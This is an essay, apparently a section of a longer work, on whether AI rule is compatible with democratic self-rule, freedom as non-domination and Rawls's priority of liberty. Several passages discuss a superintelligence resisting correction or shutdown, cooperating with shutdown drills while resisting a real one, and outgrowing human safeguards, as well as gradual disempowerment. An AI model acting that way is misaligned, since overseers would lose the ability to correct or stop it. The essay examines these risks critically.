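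It would reflect what citizens want more accurately than existing democracies do. Lafont cites evidence that politicians are often badly wrong about what their constituents want. She also cites Kolodny's distinction between correspondence, in which decisions match a person's wishes, and contributory influence, in which the person has a part in making them. An exile whose old country happens to adopt the laws she favours has correspondence but no contributory influence.

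The residents are not quite in her position, because their wishes cause the laws. Lovett and Zuehl say only that if a third party constantly arranged the world to fulfil your joint intentions, this "may not" count as your expressing them. Their caution is sensible, since an elected representative also carries out other people's intentions. The stronger objection is that the residents need not have any joint intentions. A resident can wish for lower taxes and better hospitals without deciding which to give up. She has no plan to contribute to a common decision and no reason to respond to what her neighbours want. *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (Neufeld, 2019) gives a related account that also starts from shared intentions and links full political autonomy to citizens' reasoning together in public. The residents could stop doing that altogether.

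Nor can the algorithm simply give a divided town what it wants. Suppose the town has money for one project and three equal groups of residents rank the options as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Library | Swimming pool | Tax cut |
| Another third | Swimming pool | Tax cut | Library |
| The remaining third | Tax cut | Library | Swimming pool |

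Suppose two-thirds of residents prefer a library to a pool, two-thirds prefer the pool to a tax cut, and two-thirds prefer the tax cut to the library. Whatever the algorithm chooses, a large majority would rather have something else. Even with perfect information about everyone's wishes, it needs a rule for choosing between them. Elections face the same problem, but voters can bargain, change their minds or argue for a different voting rule. Deciding what to do when wishes conflict is a large part of governing, and here the algorithm does it instead of the residents.

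A designer might improve the algorithm by having it follow the wishes people would have if they were well informed. The laws would probably be better, but the residents would have even less to do with them. Lovett and Zuehl reject a similar defence of lottocracy, a system that chooses legislators by lot. They argue that a policy does not express what citizens actually want just because they would support it if they knew more.

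But residents could also use the first algorithm to govern themselves. Suppose they choose its rule for settling conflicts, debate each question knowing that it will enact their conclusion, and can reverse the result or replace the system. It would then be a quick way of holding referendums, which Lovett and Zuehl accept as a form of joint authorship. The two versions might produce identical laws for years, but only in this one would the residents be making decisions rather than supplying data.

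Both accounts leave open that people may sometimes accept this loss. Stilz weighs a people's interest in self-determination against dangers such as civil unrest and human rights violations. Lovett and Zuehl say that a society as unjust as ours has weighty reasons to adopt even the deity's algorithm. On their view, people living under cruel laws could have good reason to accept just ones they had no part in making.

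## A friendly superintelligence as ruler

The deity's algorithm only makes laws, but a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could also enforce them and might be able to defeat anyone who tried to stop it. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people living under a superintelligence would be unfree even if it were made friendly, as many people who worry about this hope. His argument relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. The ruler he considers would be much harder to remove than Mill's good despot.

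### Pettit's account of domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. He gives the example of a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Domination comes in degrees. An employer who can dismiss a worker at will may dominate her at work but have no power over whom she marries.

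Much depends on what "arbitrary" means. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. In his later work he asks whether the people affected control the interference. A tax office interferes with everyone, but it doesn't dominate citizens who share control of the tax law and can contest their bills. Contestation matters because it lets citizens hold officials to account based on their own understanding of their interests.

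Suppose a machine's design forces it to serve people's interests as they see them, and nobody can change the design. Its interference is not arbitrary in the 1997 sense, but it is arbitrary in the later sense because the people affected have no control over it.

Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. A tenant who laughs at her landlord's jokes because he could evict her fails it. Failing the test suggests domination but doesn't define it, since people can be wrong about who has power over them.

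### Sparrow's case against a kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control we might be lucky enough for them to keep us as pets. Sparrow takes the comparison seriously. A well-fed dog with the run of the house still depends entirely on its owner. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument, which in outline runs as follows:

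1. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The third step needs the most defence, because a friendly machine might ask people what they want, listen to their debates and carry out their conclusions. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens' arguments, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check its power, as a last resort by overthrowing it. But people worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they expect it to defeat any attempt to restrain it, so it would listen to citizens only as long as it wanted to.

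Sparrow allows that people might remain free if the machine's design made it impossible for it to want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. Pettit's later account implies that Sparrow concedes too much, because people who cannot change the design do not control the machine, even if it serves them well.

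Sparrow values freedom very highly but thinks other goods can sometimes outweigh it. He accepts that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though the benefits would have to be spectacular and he would still regard the prospect as a threat. A superintelligence's rule might be worth accepting, for example, if nothing else could stop a disease that was about to kill nearly everyone.

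### Luck's good God and two futures

Luck objects that the same argument would count against an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope that no such God exists, which Luck expects many people to find hard to accept.

Some people do accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. Others can reply that nobody has to decide whether to create God, who in this comparison is good by definition, whereas people would have to build the machine and judge its goodness from its behaviour. The comparison therefore shows at most that rule by a perfectly good being might be acceptable, not that people should risk creating a being they hope is good. Luck does not claim that they should,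 and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would deserve such power.

Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as possible while something could still stop us for the right reasons. Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, new technologies make humanity decadent and fearful, and it decides to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first, humanity's own superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can do so, and it prevents the attack.

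The second future is clearly better, but this does not show that we should accept domination. Luck also gives the example of stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. A law against this rightly interferes with the parent, but it does not dominate him if he shares control of the law. People can want someone to have the power to stop them and still want that person to be accountable to them. Luck needs a case in which no power under human control would be enough to stop the wrongdoer, and so supposes that all of humanity has gone wrong together. Even then, a follower of Pettit can prefer the second future on grounds of freedom, because humanity dominates everyone else in the first.

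Luck's story also justifies less power than the machine would have. The need to prevent a war of extermination does not justify letting a machine set taxes or close hospitals. But a machine that could stop a war humanity was determined to fight could probably overrule people on taxes too, even if the constitution forbade it. To gain protection against a rare atrocity, people would have to depend on the machine's restraint in everything else. Unlike readers of the story, they would not know that it would intervene only when it was right.

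Luck also draws support from parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy, but should use the least dominating arrangement they can. Luck takes this to show only that domination is sometimes permissible, and does not argue that adults are as immature as children. Davidson (2025) comes closer to that claim in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he thinks that if AI shared our aims and was much more competent than us, leaving big decisions to people might be like leaving them to a ten-year-old.

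Parents' power is easier to justify than a superintelligence's would be because it is temporary and others can check it. Good parents prepare their children to live without them, and courts and relatives can step in when parents behave badly. A superintelligence's lead over people would probably grow, and nobody would be able to supervise it, so the case for parental power does not extend to it.

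### If no person stands above another

Sparks and Jayaram think that only an agent with a will can dominate people. If they are right, a program that scores bids cannot dominate anyone, but a superintelligence that made plans and resisted interference would be much more like an agent. Sparrow wonders whether a machine would still count as an agent if its design fixed what it could want. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

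Kolodny's objection to hierarchy, that it makes some people inferior to others, poses a different problem for Sparrow. If a superintelligence ruled everyone equally, a minister and a benefit claimant would be in the same position. Both might be powerless, but no other person would rule them, so Kolodny's objection would seem not to apply.

That depends on who designs, owns and can alter the machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how early technical and political decisions can leave "foundational imprints" on the behaviour of later AI systems. For example, tests suggest that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, consistent with China's content rules. Elon Musk and his company xAI have promoted their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". If a system like this governed a country, its makers' opinions could shape laws that everyone else had to obey.

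The power to alter the machine matters even more. If its owners or a president can alter it, everyone else is their inferior, however kindly the machine treats people. Nobody is inferior if all citizens share that power equally, but then the citizens still rule and have only delegated work to the machine.

The complaint about human superiors disappears completely only if nobody can alter the machine. Its designers would have had enormous power over later generations, but after their deaths the machine would no longer place any living person above another. People would still lack collective self-determination, as they do under a constitution they cannot amend. Making the machine unalterable would free them from human superiors, but it would also leave them no way to return to self-rule.

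### Whether people could take control back

People might lose the ability to take control back even if no machine tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, so a government that ruined its workforce would soon run short of money. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, a government would lose much less by neglecting its people. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

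Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Oversight boards would still meet, but they might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing. International competition would discourage any country from keeping slower human officials. Even generous policies could weaken citizens. People who lost their wages and lived on payments funded by taxes on AI companies would depend more on the government, which would need them less.

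Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more reason companies and states have to evade it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

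Davidson, in notes he calls very rough, disagrees about who would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies and machines, and AI could invest their income for them. He expects that if AI systems did what their owners intended, power would concentrate in a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that works as intended. In that last case, the few dozen people in charge would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing power, and a strong reason to agree on a way to stop it.

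Davidson is probably right that leaders would resist losing control. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that leaders can lose power while keeping their offices, since the British government still acts in the name of a king who decides very little. But British kings lost their power largely through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, not because they failed to notice it going. Other citizens would still lose control whether or not leaders kept it. The complaint of inferiority would also be stronger in the future Davidson thinks more likely, because some people really would stand above the rest.

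Davidson also argues that people can deal with these problems as they emerge, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Waiting for problems to emerge makes sense if people will still be able to act on what they learn, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose that ability. A sensible compromise would be to hand over decisions that people can easily take back, learn from the results, and refuse any transfer that would weaken people's power to respond.

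Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe the pressures that make people weaker but not the resistance these would provoke. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters used a strike in 2023 to demand protection against AI. Many of those now at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than the textile workers did. Resistance makes it less likely that people will lose power quietly, but it may still fail. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and protest has already become less effective where Chinese police use facial recognition. Jedlička also points out that sunk costs and routines can make a technology hard to abandon even when a better one exists.

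Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an arrangement designed to preserve self-rule, in which a constitution gives a superintelligence one limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must regularly renew its mandate. Even though the machine is trying to do its job, Rost thinks these limits would be hard to maintain. A legal power to override the machine achieves little if people cannot tell when to use it or if the machine can get around it. Legislatures might also keep extending its mandate because it had done well so far, approving each step without ever deciding to hand over government as a whole.

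Safeguards could also fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else, because they can see for themselves whether inflation is on target. Suppose a government has three safeguards and each misses 30% of serious mistakes. If they fail independently, only 2.7% get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if every safeguard depends on the same officials' understanding of the machine, they may all miss the same mistakes, and up to 30% get through.

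Rost takes these standards from democratic and republican theory, so they may seem unfair to a ruler that nobody can understand. Rost replies that existing institutions do well on some of the standards and badly on others, which suggests that the test is fair. This will not persuade an instrumentalist who cares only about results. The better reply is that somebody has to judge the results. If only the machine can judge whether a measure of public health captures what people value, citizens have to trust that it is governing well.

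To take back control, people would have to notice that something was wrong, stop the machine, and then govern without it. A government could test whether it can still govern without AI by regularly running a tax office that way for a month. If the office could not cope, the government would already be close to surrendering control. But these drills offer little protection against a machine able to resist, because it could cooperate with every drill and still resist a real attempt to stop it.

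Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. Rost notes that nobody has shown how to guarantee it in a system that can resist correction. Even if somebody did, the system would have to accept correction from particular people, and if they all worked for the company that built it, the public would still have no control.

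### What AI developers promise

Leading developers say they want people to stay in control. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says humanity should control how AI is used. It also opposes using the models to erode civic participation, and tells them not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to arrange this. Google's AI principles promise appropriate human oversight.

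Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, warns more directly against giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. It tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It argues that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Livermore makes a similar argument for officials who can refuse orders.

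These commitments count against building the kind of ruler Sparrow fears. But in practice much of the human control they describe belongs to the developer, which trains the model and can correct it or switch it off. Citizens share in that control only if they can control the developer. A company can rewrite its principles, and its competitors need not adopt them. People who rely on those principles alone are like Pettit's horse, free as long as the rider chooses to leave the reins loose. To be free in Pettit's sense, they would need laws they could change through their representatives, and courts that could enforce those laws against the company.

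## Can democracy have a price? Survey experiments and Rawls's priority of liberty

If Sparrow is right that spectacular benefits could justify living as an AI's pets, then it can be right to give up freedom for a large enough gain. Researchers have tried to find out what gains ordinary people would accept in exchange for democracy by asking them to choose between imaginary societies. The philosopher John Rawls thought that a reasonably prosperous society should refuse such an exchange, however large the gain.

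### How much income would make up for losing elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of three countries: Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in six ways: whether people chose the national government in free elections, the respondent's own income, the country's average income, inequality, whether public health insurance existed, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

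This method, called a conjoint experiment, makes people give something up. In most countries over 90% of people tell pollsters that they prefer democracy to the alternatives, but they don't have to give up anything to say so. Because the features vary randomly, researchers can also work out how much each one adds to a society's rating. If free elections add two points on average, and extra income equal to the national average adds one, then elections are worth two average incomes. The table gives each feature's actual price, which is the extra personal income that would make up for losing it.

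| Feature lost | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% of average income | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |

Someone on the average income would therefore want it to roughly triple before giving up elections. The French figure is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 125% to 350%.

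Adserà and colleagues also predicted from the ratings that, if two societies differed only in whether they held elections, about 75% of respondents would vote for the one that did. Most would still choose elections until personal and national incomes in the other society were about 400% higher for the Brazilians and French, and 500% higher for the Americans. But a slight majority of French respondents would choose a society without elections if it provided public health insurance and rewarded effort while the democracy did neither.

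The prices are extrapolated to incomes that respondents never considered. The highest personal income on offer was 1.25 times the average, so a price of two extra incomes is reliable only if every extra euro matters as much as the first. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a discussion paper by the same researchers that has not been peer reviewed, tested personal incomes up to about 2.8 times the average in eight countries in 2025. Raising an income from twice the average to two and a half times hardly changed the ratings. At that level, a straight-line estimate exaggerates the effect of money, and some people might refuse to give up elections for any income.

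The later study also found much larger differences between countries. The median respondent in Argentina wanted an extra 170% of the average income to give up elections. The figure was 119% in the United States, 90% in Mexico, 80% in South Africa, 67% in the Philippines, 46% in India, 41% in Singapore and 27% in China. *Trading Democracy for Governance* (2021), an essay based on surveys in 72 societies, reports a similar pattern, with Asians and North Africans most willing to trade democratic principles for practical gains and Americans and Latin Americans least willing.

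The price also depends on how researchers ask. The first study put the American price at 219%, and the second put it at roughly half that. Americans may have changed their minds, but the second study also offered higher incomes and added crime to the list of features. Even within the second study, the American figures range from about one average income to three. Northwestern University (2026) describes another American experiment, with more than 600 people, in which support for democratic principles fell substantially when the choice involved economic hardship. Safety may matter more than money. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) found that many people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States would give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to become wealthier.

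### What the prices measure

Admirers of Lee Kuan Yew could argue that people in Singapore and China seem to give up little that they value. But respondents in China had never chosen their national government, and some may have been guarded in their answers. And if Mill was right that people without a voice stop caring about public affairs, a low price may result from losing self-rule rather than show that the loss is small.

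Pricing elections in money also makes poor people seem to value them less. At comparable purchasing power, Brazilians would have given up elections for about $2,100 a month and Americans for about $13,200. The 2026 study helps explain this difference. Elections added about as much to a society's appeal whether it offered the respondent a low or a high income, but respondents wanted much less money to give up elections when the income was low, because they needed the money more. A government that bought control from its citizens at these prices would buy it from the poorest first, even if they valued it as much as everyone else.

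Finally, the experiments put a price only on free elections, which are one part of democratic control. Respondents received no information about courts, newspapers or who would rule in place of an elected government. Some may have wanted elections mainly because they expected them to bring good government. Adserà and colleagues reduce this problem by stating each society's income and health system separately, but accept that they cannot rule it out.

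### Whether people want an algorithm to decide

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, ran an online experiment in which 572 people judged EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an algorithm alone, or by politicians working with an algorithm. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, but they saw no difference in the process or expected results when politicians worked with an algorithm. They tended to regard decisions by an algorithm alone as illegitimate.

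Chatbots have since given many people first-hand experience of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that runs regular international surveys, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. About 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when CIP asked people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 66% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 71% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Only 4% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 50% wanted one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them.

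These answers suggest that many people already distinguish, as Estlund does, between knowing best and having the right to rule. They also fit the idea of a decision box that advises but does not decide. But they come from an online panel in which two-thirds of participants were under 35, and CIP does not present them as a representative poll. Some of CIP's other figures are hard to reconcile. *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% think AI could decide better than their representatives, while the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives. In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people who trusted chatbots did not extend that trust to the companies that make them, which matters because a government run by chatbot would probably depend on one of those companies.

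### Why Rawls gives liberty priority

Surveys can show what people would accept in exchange for political liberty, but not whether a just society would offer the exchange. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it would not. His first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, freedom of speech, and the political liberties to vote and stand for office. It has lexical priority over his second principle, which governs social and economic inequalities, so "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", as Pomona College's *Rawls on Liberty* (2015) puts it. Whitfield notes in *The Priority of Liberty* (2009) that Rawls also ranks justice ahead of efficiency. On Rawls's view, then, a government could not defend a loss of political liberty by pointing to cheaper administration.

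The rule lets one basic liberty limit another. A constitution may stop a majority from banning a religion, which restricts political liberty to protect freedom of conscience. Suppose binding judges to a bail model reduced citizens' control over the courts. A follower of Rawls could still consider doing so if it kept innocent people out of jail, because that would be a gain in liberty, but not to save money on court staff.

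Rawls defends this ranking by imagining people who must choose principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, religion or aims. He thinks they would not risk losing the freedom to practise their religion or take part in politics for money they might not need. In 1971 he added that extra wealth matters less to people as their society grows richer, while their interest in liberty grows stronger. He also thought that people need self-respect, and that equal citizenship can give it to everyone, whatever they earn. This last reason, like Kolodny's objection to hierarchy, has less force against a machine that ruled everybody equally.

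The priority of liberty holds only under reasonably favourable conditions. Rawls accepts that a very poor or disordered society may have to limit some liberties, but only as far as necessary to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy them. This exception resembles Lee's claim that development must come first, but to rely on it, Lee's followers would have to show that a country could not develop with elections, and the growth record provides little evidence of that.

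### Hart's objection and Rawls's answer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published the best-known criticism of this ranking in 1973. He objected, among other things, that liberties conflict and that counting them cannot settle the conflict. Rules of debate, for example, limit when people may speak so that others can hear and answer. They make sense because a useful discussion is worth more than the freedom to interrupt, not because they leave people with more liberty. Someone therefore has to judge how valuable each liberty is, and Rawls's phrase "only for the sake of liberty" seems to leave out that judgment.

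In his other objection, Hart imagined a society in which most people, or even all, cared little about some of their political rights and would accept authoritarian government for a great increase in prosperity. He asked why people choosing principles without knowing their own aims should forbid this exchange. Edward (2022), in *What “everyone” needs to know?*, discusses the two worst cases that Hart compares. Without a priority rule, the worst-off person longs to take part in politics and cares nothing for the extra wealth. With the rule, the worst-off person is poor and would gladly give up political rights for a better standard of living. People who do not know which of these they will be cannot tell which would be worse.

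One reply is that in a wealthy enough society nearly everyone would prefer liberty. Course notes from Pomona College raise two good questions about this reply: is it true of nearly everyone, and why would a society need a rule against giving up liberty if hardly anyone wants to? The notes suggest that the rule might protect the majority's liberty from a powerful minority.

The survey experiments support part of Rawls's factual claim. As people's incomes rise, they value extra money much less but still value elections as much. The amount of money they would accept to give up elections therefore rises, but they would still make the trade, and the preference for elections is far from universal. In the 2023 study, about a fifth of respondents put a negative value on democracy, though mostly a small one. In Singapore, one of the richest countries, the median price was less than half the average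 income. The priority of liberty therefore needs a justification that does not depend on what nearly everyone prefers.

Rawls revised his account of liberty in a lecture published in 1982, which he later included in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He replaced the demand for the most extensive liberty with one for a "fully adequate scheme" of specific liberties. *What Are Basic Liberties?* describes the two stages of this approach. Rawls first lists the basic liberties under general headings, then specifies what each one covers and settles conflicts between them. Rules of debate can therefore regulate free speech without counting as a sacrifice of it. This largely meets Hart's first objection, because Rawls now openly judges which liberties matter and why.

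To decide which ones matter, he asks what citizens need to develop and use two abilities. The first is the ability to understand and act on principles of justice, which requires political liberty and free political speech. The second is the ability to form and revise their own idea of a good life, which requires freedom of conscience and association. Rawls thinks people have a fundamental interest in these abilities, which they should not trade for income.

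This answers Hart's second objection only for people who accept that picture of citizens. Hart's poor man might say that he cares more about his children's health than about exercising his sense of justice in politics. Rawls can reply that his theory is for a democratic society, whose members already regard one another as free and equal. But an instrumentalist such as Arneson would ask why this idea of citizenship should outweigh a large improvement in the poor man's life.

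### Two societies and three ways to compare them

Suppose citizens of society A have democratic control and an average income of 100, while those of society B have no control and an average income of 300. One way to compare the societies is to add a fixed value for control, *k*, to A's income:

value of A = 100 + *k*

value of B = B's income

If *k* is 150, A is worth 250 and B is better. If *k* is 250, A is worth 350 and is better unless B's income rises above 350. Under lexical priority, B's income makes no difference.

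| How to value control | B's income is 300 | B's income is 400 | B's income is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 150 | B is better | B is better | B is better |
| *k* = 250 | A is better | B is better | B is better |
| Lexical priority | A is better | A is better | A is better |

The survey prices can serve as rough values of *k*. At the 2023 American price of 219, A is worth 319, which is more than B's 300. At the 2026 price of 119, A is worth 219, which is less. Since the result reverses depending on which survey is used, the calculation is a weak basis for giving up elections, particularly if people could not get them back.

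The formula also treats every unit of income as equally valuable. Suppose instead that income above 200 adds nothing to people's lives, a simplified version of the pattern in the 2026 study. B can then never be worth more than 200, so if *k* is 150, A is better whatever income B offers. But if A's people had an income of only 20, A would be worth 170, and they would do better in B. A society that put a finite value on control could therefore refuse every offer of more income once it was comfortable and still accept some when it was poor. This comes close to Rawls's rule and his exception for unfavourable conditions, without lexical priority. It differs from his rule because lives, health and safety may keep mattering long after extra income stops mattering.

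### Is lexical priority fanatical?

Critics call a ranking fanatical if it lets the smallest amount of one good outweigh any amount of another. If every bit of democratic control had lexical priority, a country could not postpone a local election by a week to end a famine. Risk makes the problem worse. Suppose a government can spend its next billion euros on hospitals or on slightly reducing a one-in-a-million chance of a stolen election. Strict priority would require it to spend that billion, and the one after it, on protecting the election.

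Rawls's rule is less extreme than this. It covers only a list of basic liberties rather than every public decision, and it requires an adequate scheme of those liberties rather than the largest possible one. In *Political Liberalism* he also suggests that meeting people's basic needs may come before the first principle, since starving people cannot use their rights. A week's delay to prevent a famine would be easy to defend on these terms. But his rule would still forbid citizens to give up their political liberties for greater prosperity, however large the gain, and its critics object to this.

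On a weaker view, only a minimum of control has priority. Citizens might insist on being able to replace their lawmakers, find out how public systems work, and change or abolish those systems, but be willing to trade away any control beyond that. They could then let software time traffic lights to shorten journeys, but not let it decide whether to hold elections. It is hard to decide where to set the minimum, because a small loss that left citizens just below it would be unacceptable whatever they gained in return, while a slightly smaller loss that left them just above it could be weighed against the benefits in the ordinary way.

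Another weaker view gives democratic control a very large but finite weight, as Sparrow does for freedom. This avoids the sharp line and lets control give way in a real catastrophe, but it also gives a ruler a reason to exaggerate threats. Many constitutions deal with this by allowing emergency powers only for a limited time and letting parliament or the courts end them.

The minimum seems the better guide for designing institutions, with an exception for real catastrophes. Any line will be somewhat arbitrary, as a voting age is, but a public line is harder for a government to move than a weight in its calculations. The powers in the minimum also matter especially because citizens use them to correct mistakes about everything else, including where the line should be.

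### Could citizens vote control away?

Suppose citizens understand all this and vote for B anyway. Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have denied that they could. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that people who renounce their liberty also renounce their humanity, their rights and their duties. He thought an agreement that gave one side absolute authority and required unlimited obedience from the other was void, since a party with a right to everything owes nothing in return. He also thought that a people that simply promised to obey would stop being a people.

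The argument about the agreement is the more useful one today. If B's ruler later cut incomes from 300 to 80, citizens could complain that the ruler had broken its promise, but they would have given up the power to enforce it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considered someone who agrees to become a slave. We normally respect people's choices because we value their freedom, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be free to give up his freedom. The same reasoning applies to a referendum that abolishes all later votes, because its authority comes from the people's claim to decide, which they will still have after the referendum.

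A defender of the exchange can answer that people often bind themselves, for example by taking on a mortgage or making lifelong vows, and that refusing to enforce a considered choice is paternalistic. This is a serious objection to stopping an individual, but it is weaker for a country, because a majority would be giving up other people's control as well as its own. Even at an income just high enough for a bare majority of Adserà and colleagues' respondents to choose a society without elections, nearly half would still refuse, so that income would not compensate them for the loss.

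Even a unanimous vote would leave out later generations. Rousseau wrote that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. The French constitution of 1793 declared that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Still, every generation restricts the next to some extent by leaving it debts, buildings and a changed climate. A supporter of B could add that children born there would inherit three times the income, and that nobody asks children born in A whether they would rather be rich. But A's children could vote to join B when they grew up, whereas B's children could not vote to return to A.

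These arguments count against surrendering self-rule, but not against delegating power. The citizens in Hart's example could try authoritarian government for ten years if they were sure of getting their rights back, but by then the ruler might be able to refuse to return them.

### Central banks

Independent central banks are the usual example of a democracy giving up control for better results. A government facing an election may be tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom, even if inflation follows. Many countries have therefore given the decision to officials whom ministers cannot easily overrule. A defender of algorithmic government could ask why citizens may give up control of interest rates but not of taxes or speed limits.

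In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. Parliament established this arrangement by an ordinary act in 1998 and could end it with another. The act also lets the Treasury give the Bank instructions in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval. Voters who dislike the arrangement can elect a government that promises to change it, so the arrangement passes the test that the referendum on B fails.

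The European Central Bank is further from democratic control. Its independence rests on treaties that member states can change only unanimously, and those treaties contain no procedure for a country to leave the euro while staying in the EU. Voters in one country therefore cannot take back control of interest rates through an ordinary election, although they still elect a government that could negotiate a change. A democracy can thus make delegation very hard to reverse without giving up elections.

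A parliament could apply the British terms to software by giving it a single task and a public target, and keeping the power to end the arrangement by ordinary law. Those terms might suit a program that set interest rates, but they would not suit one that chose the country's goals, because parliament would then have no target to hold it to.
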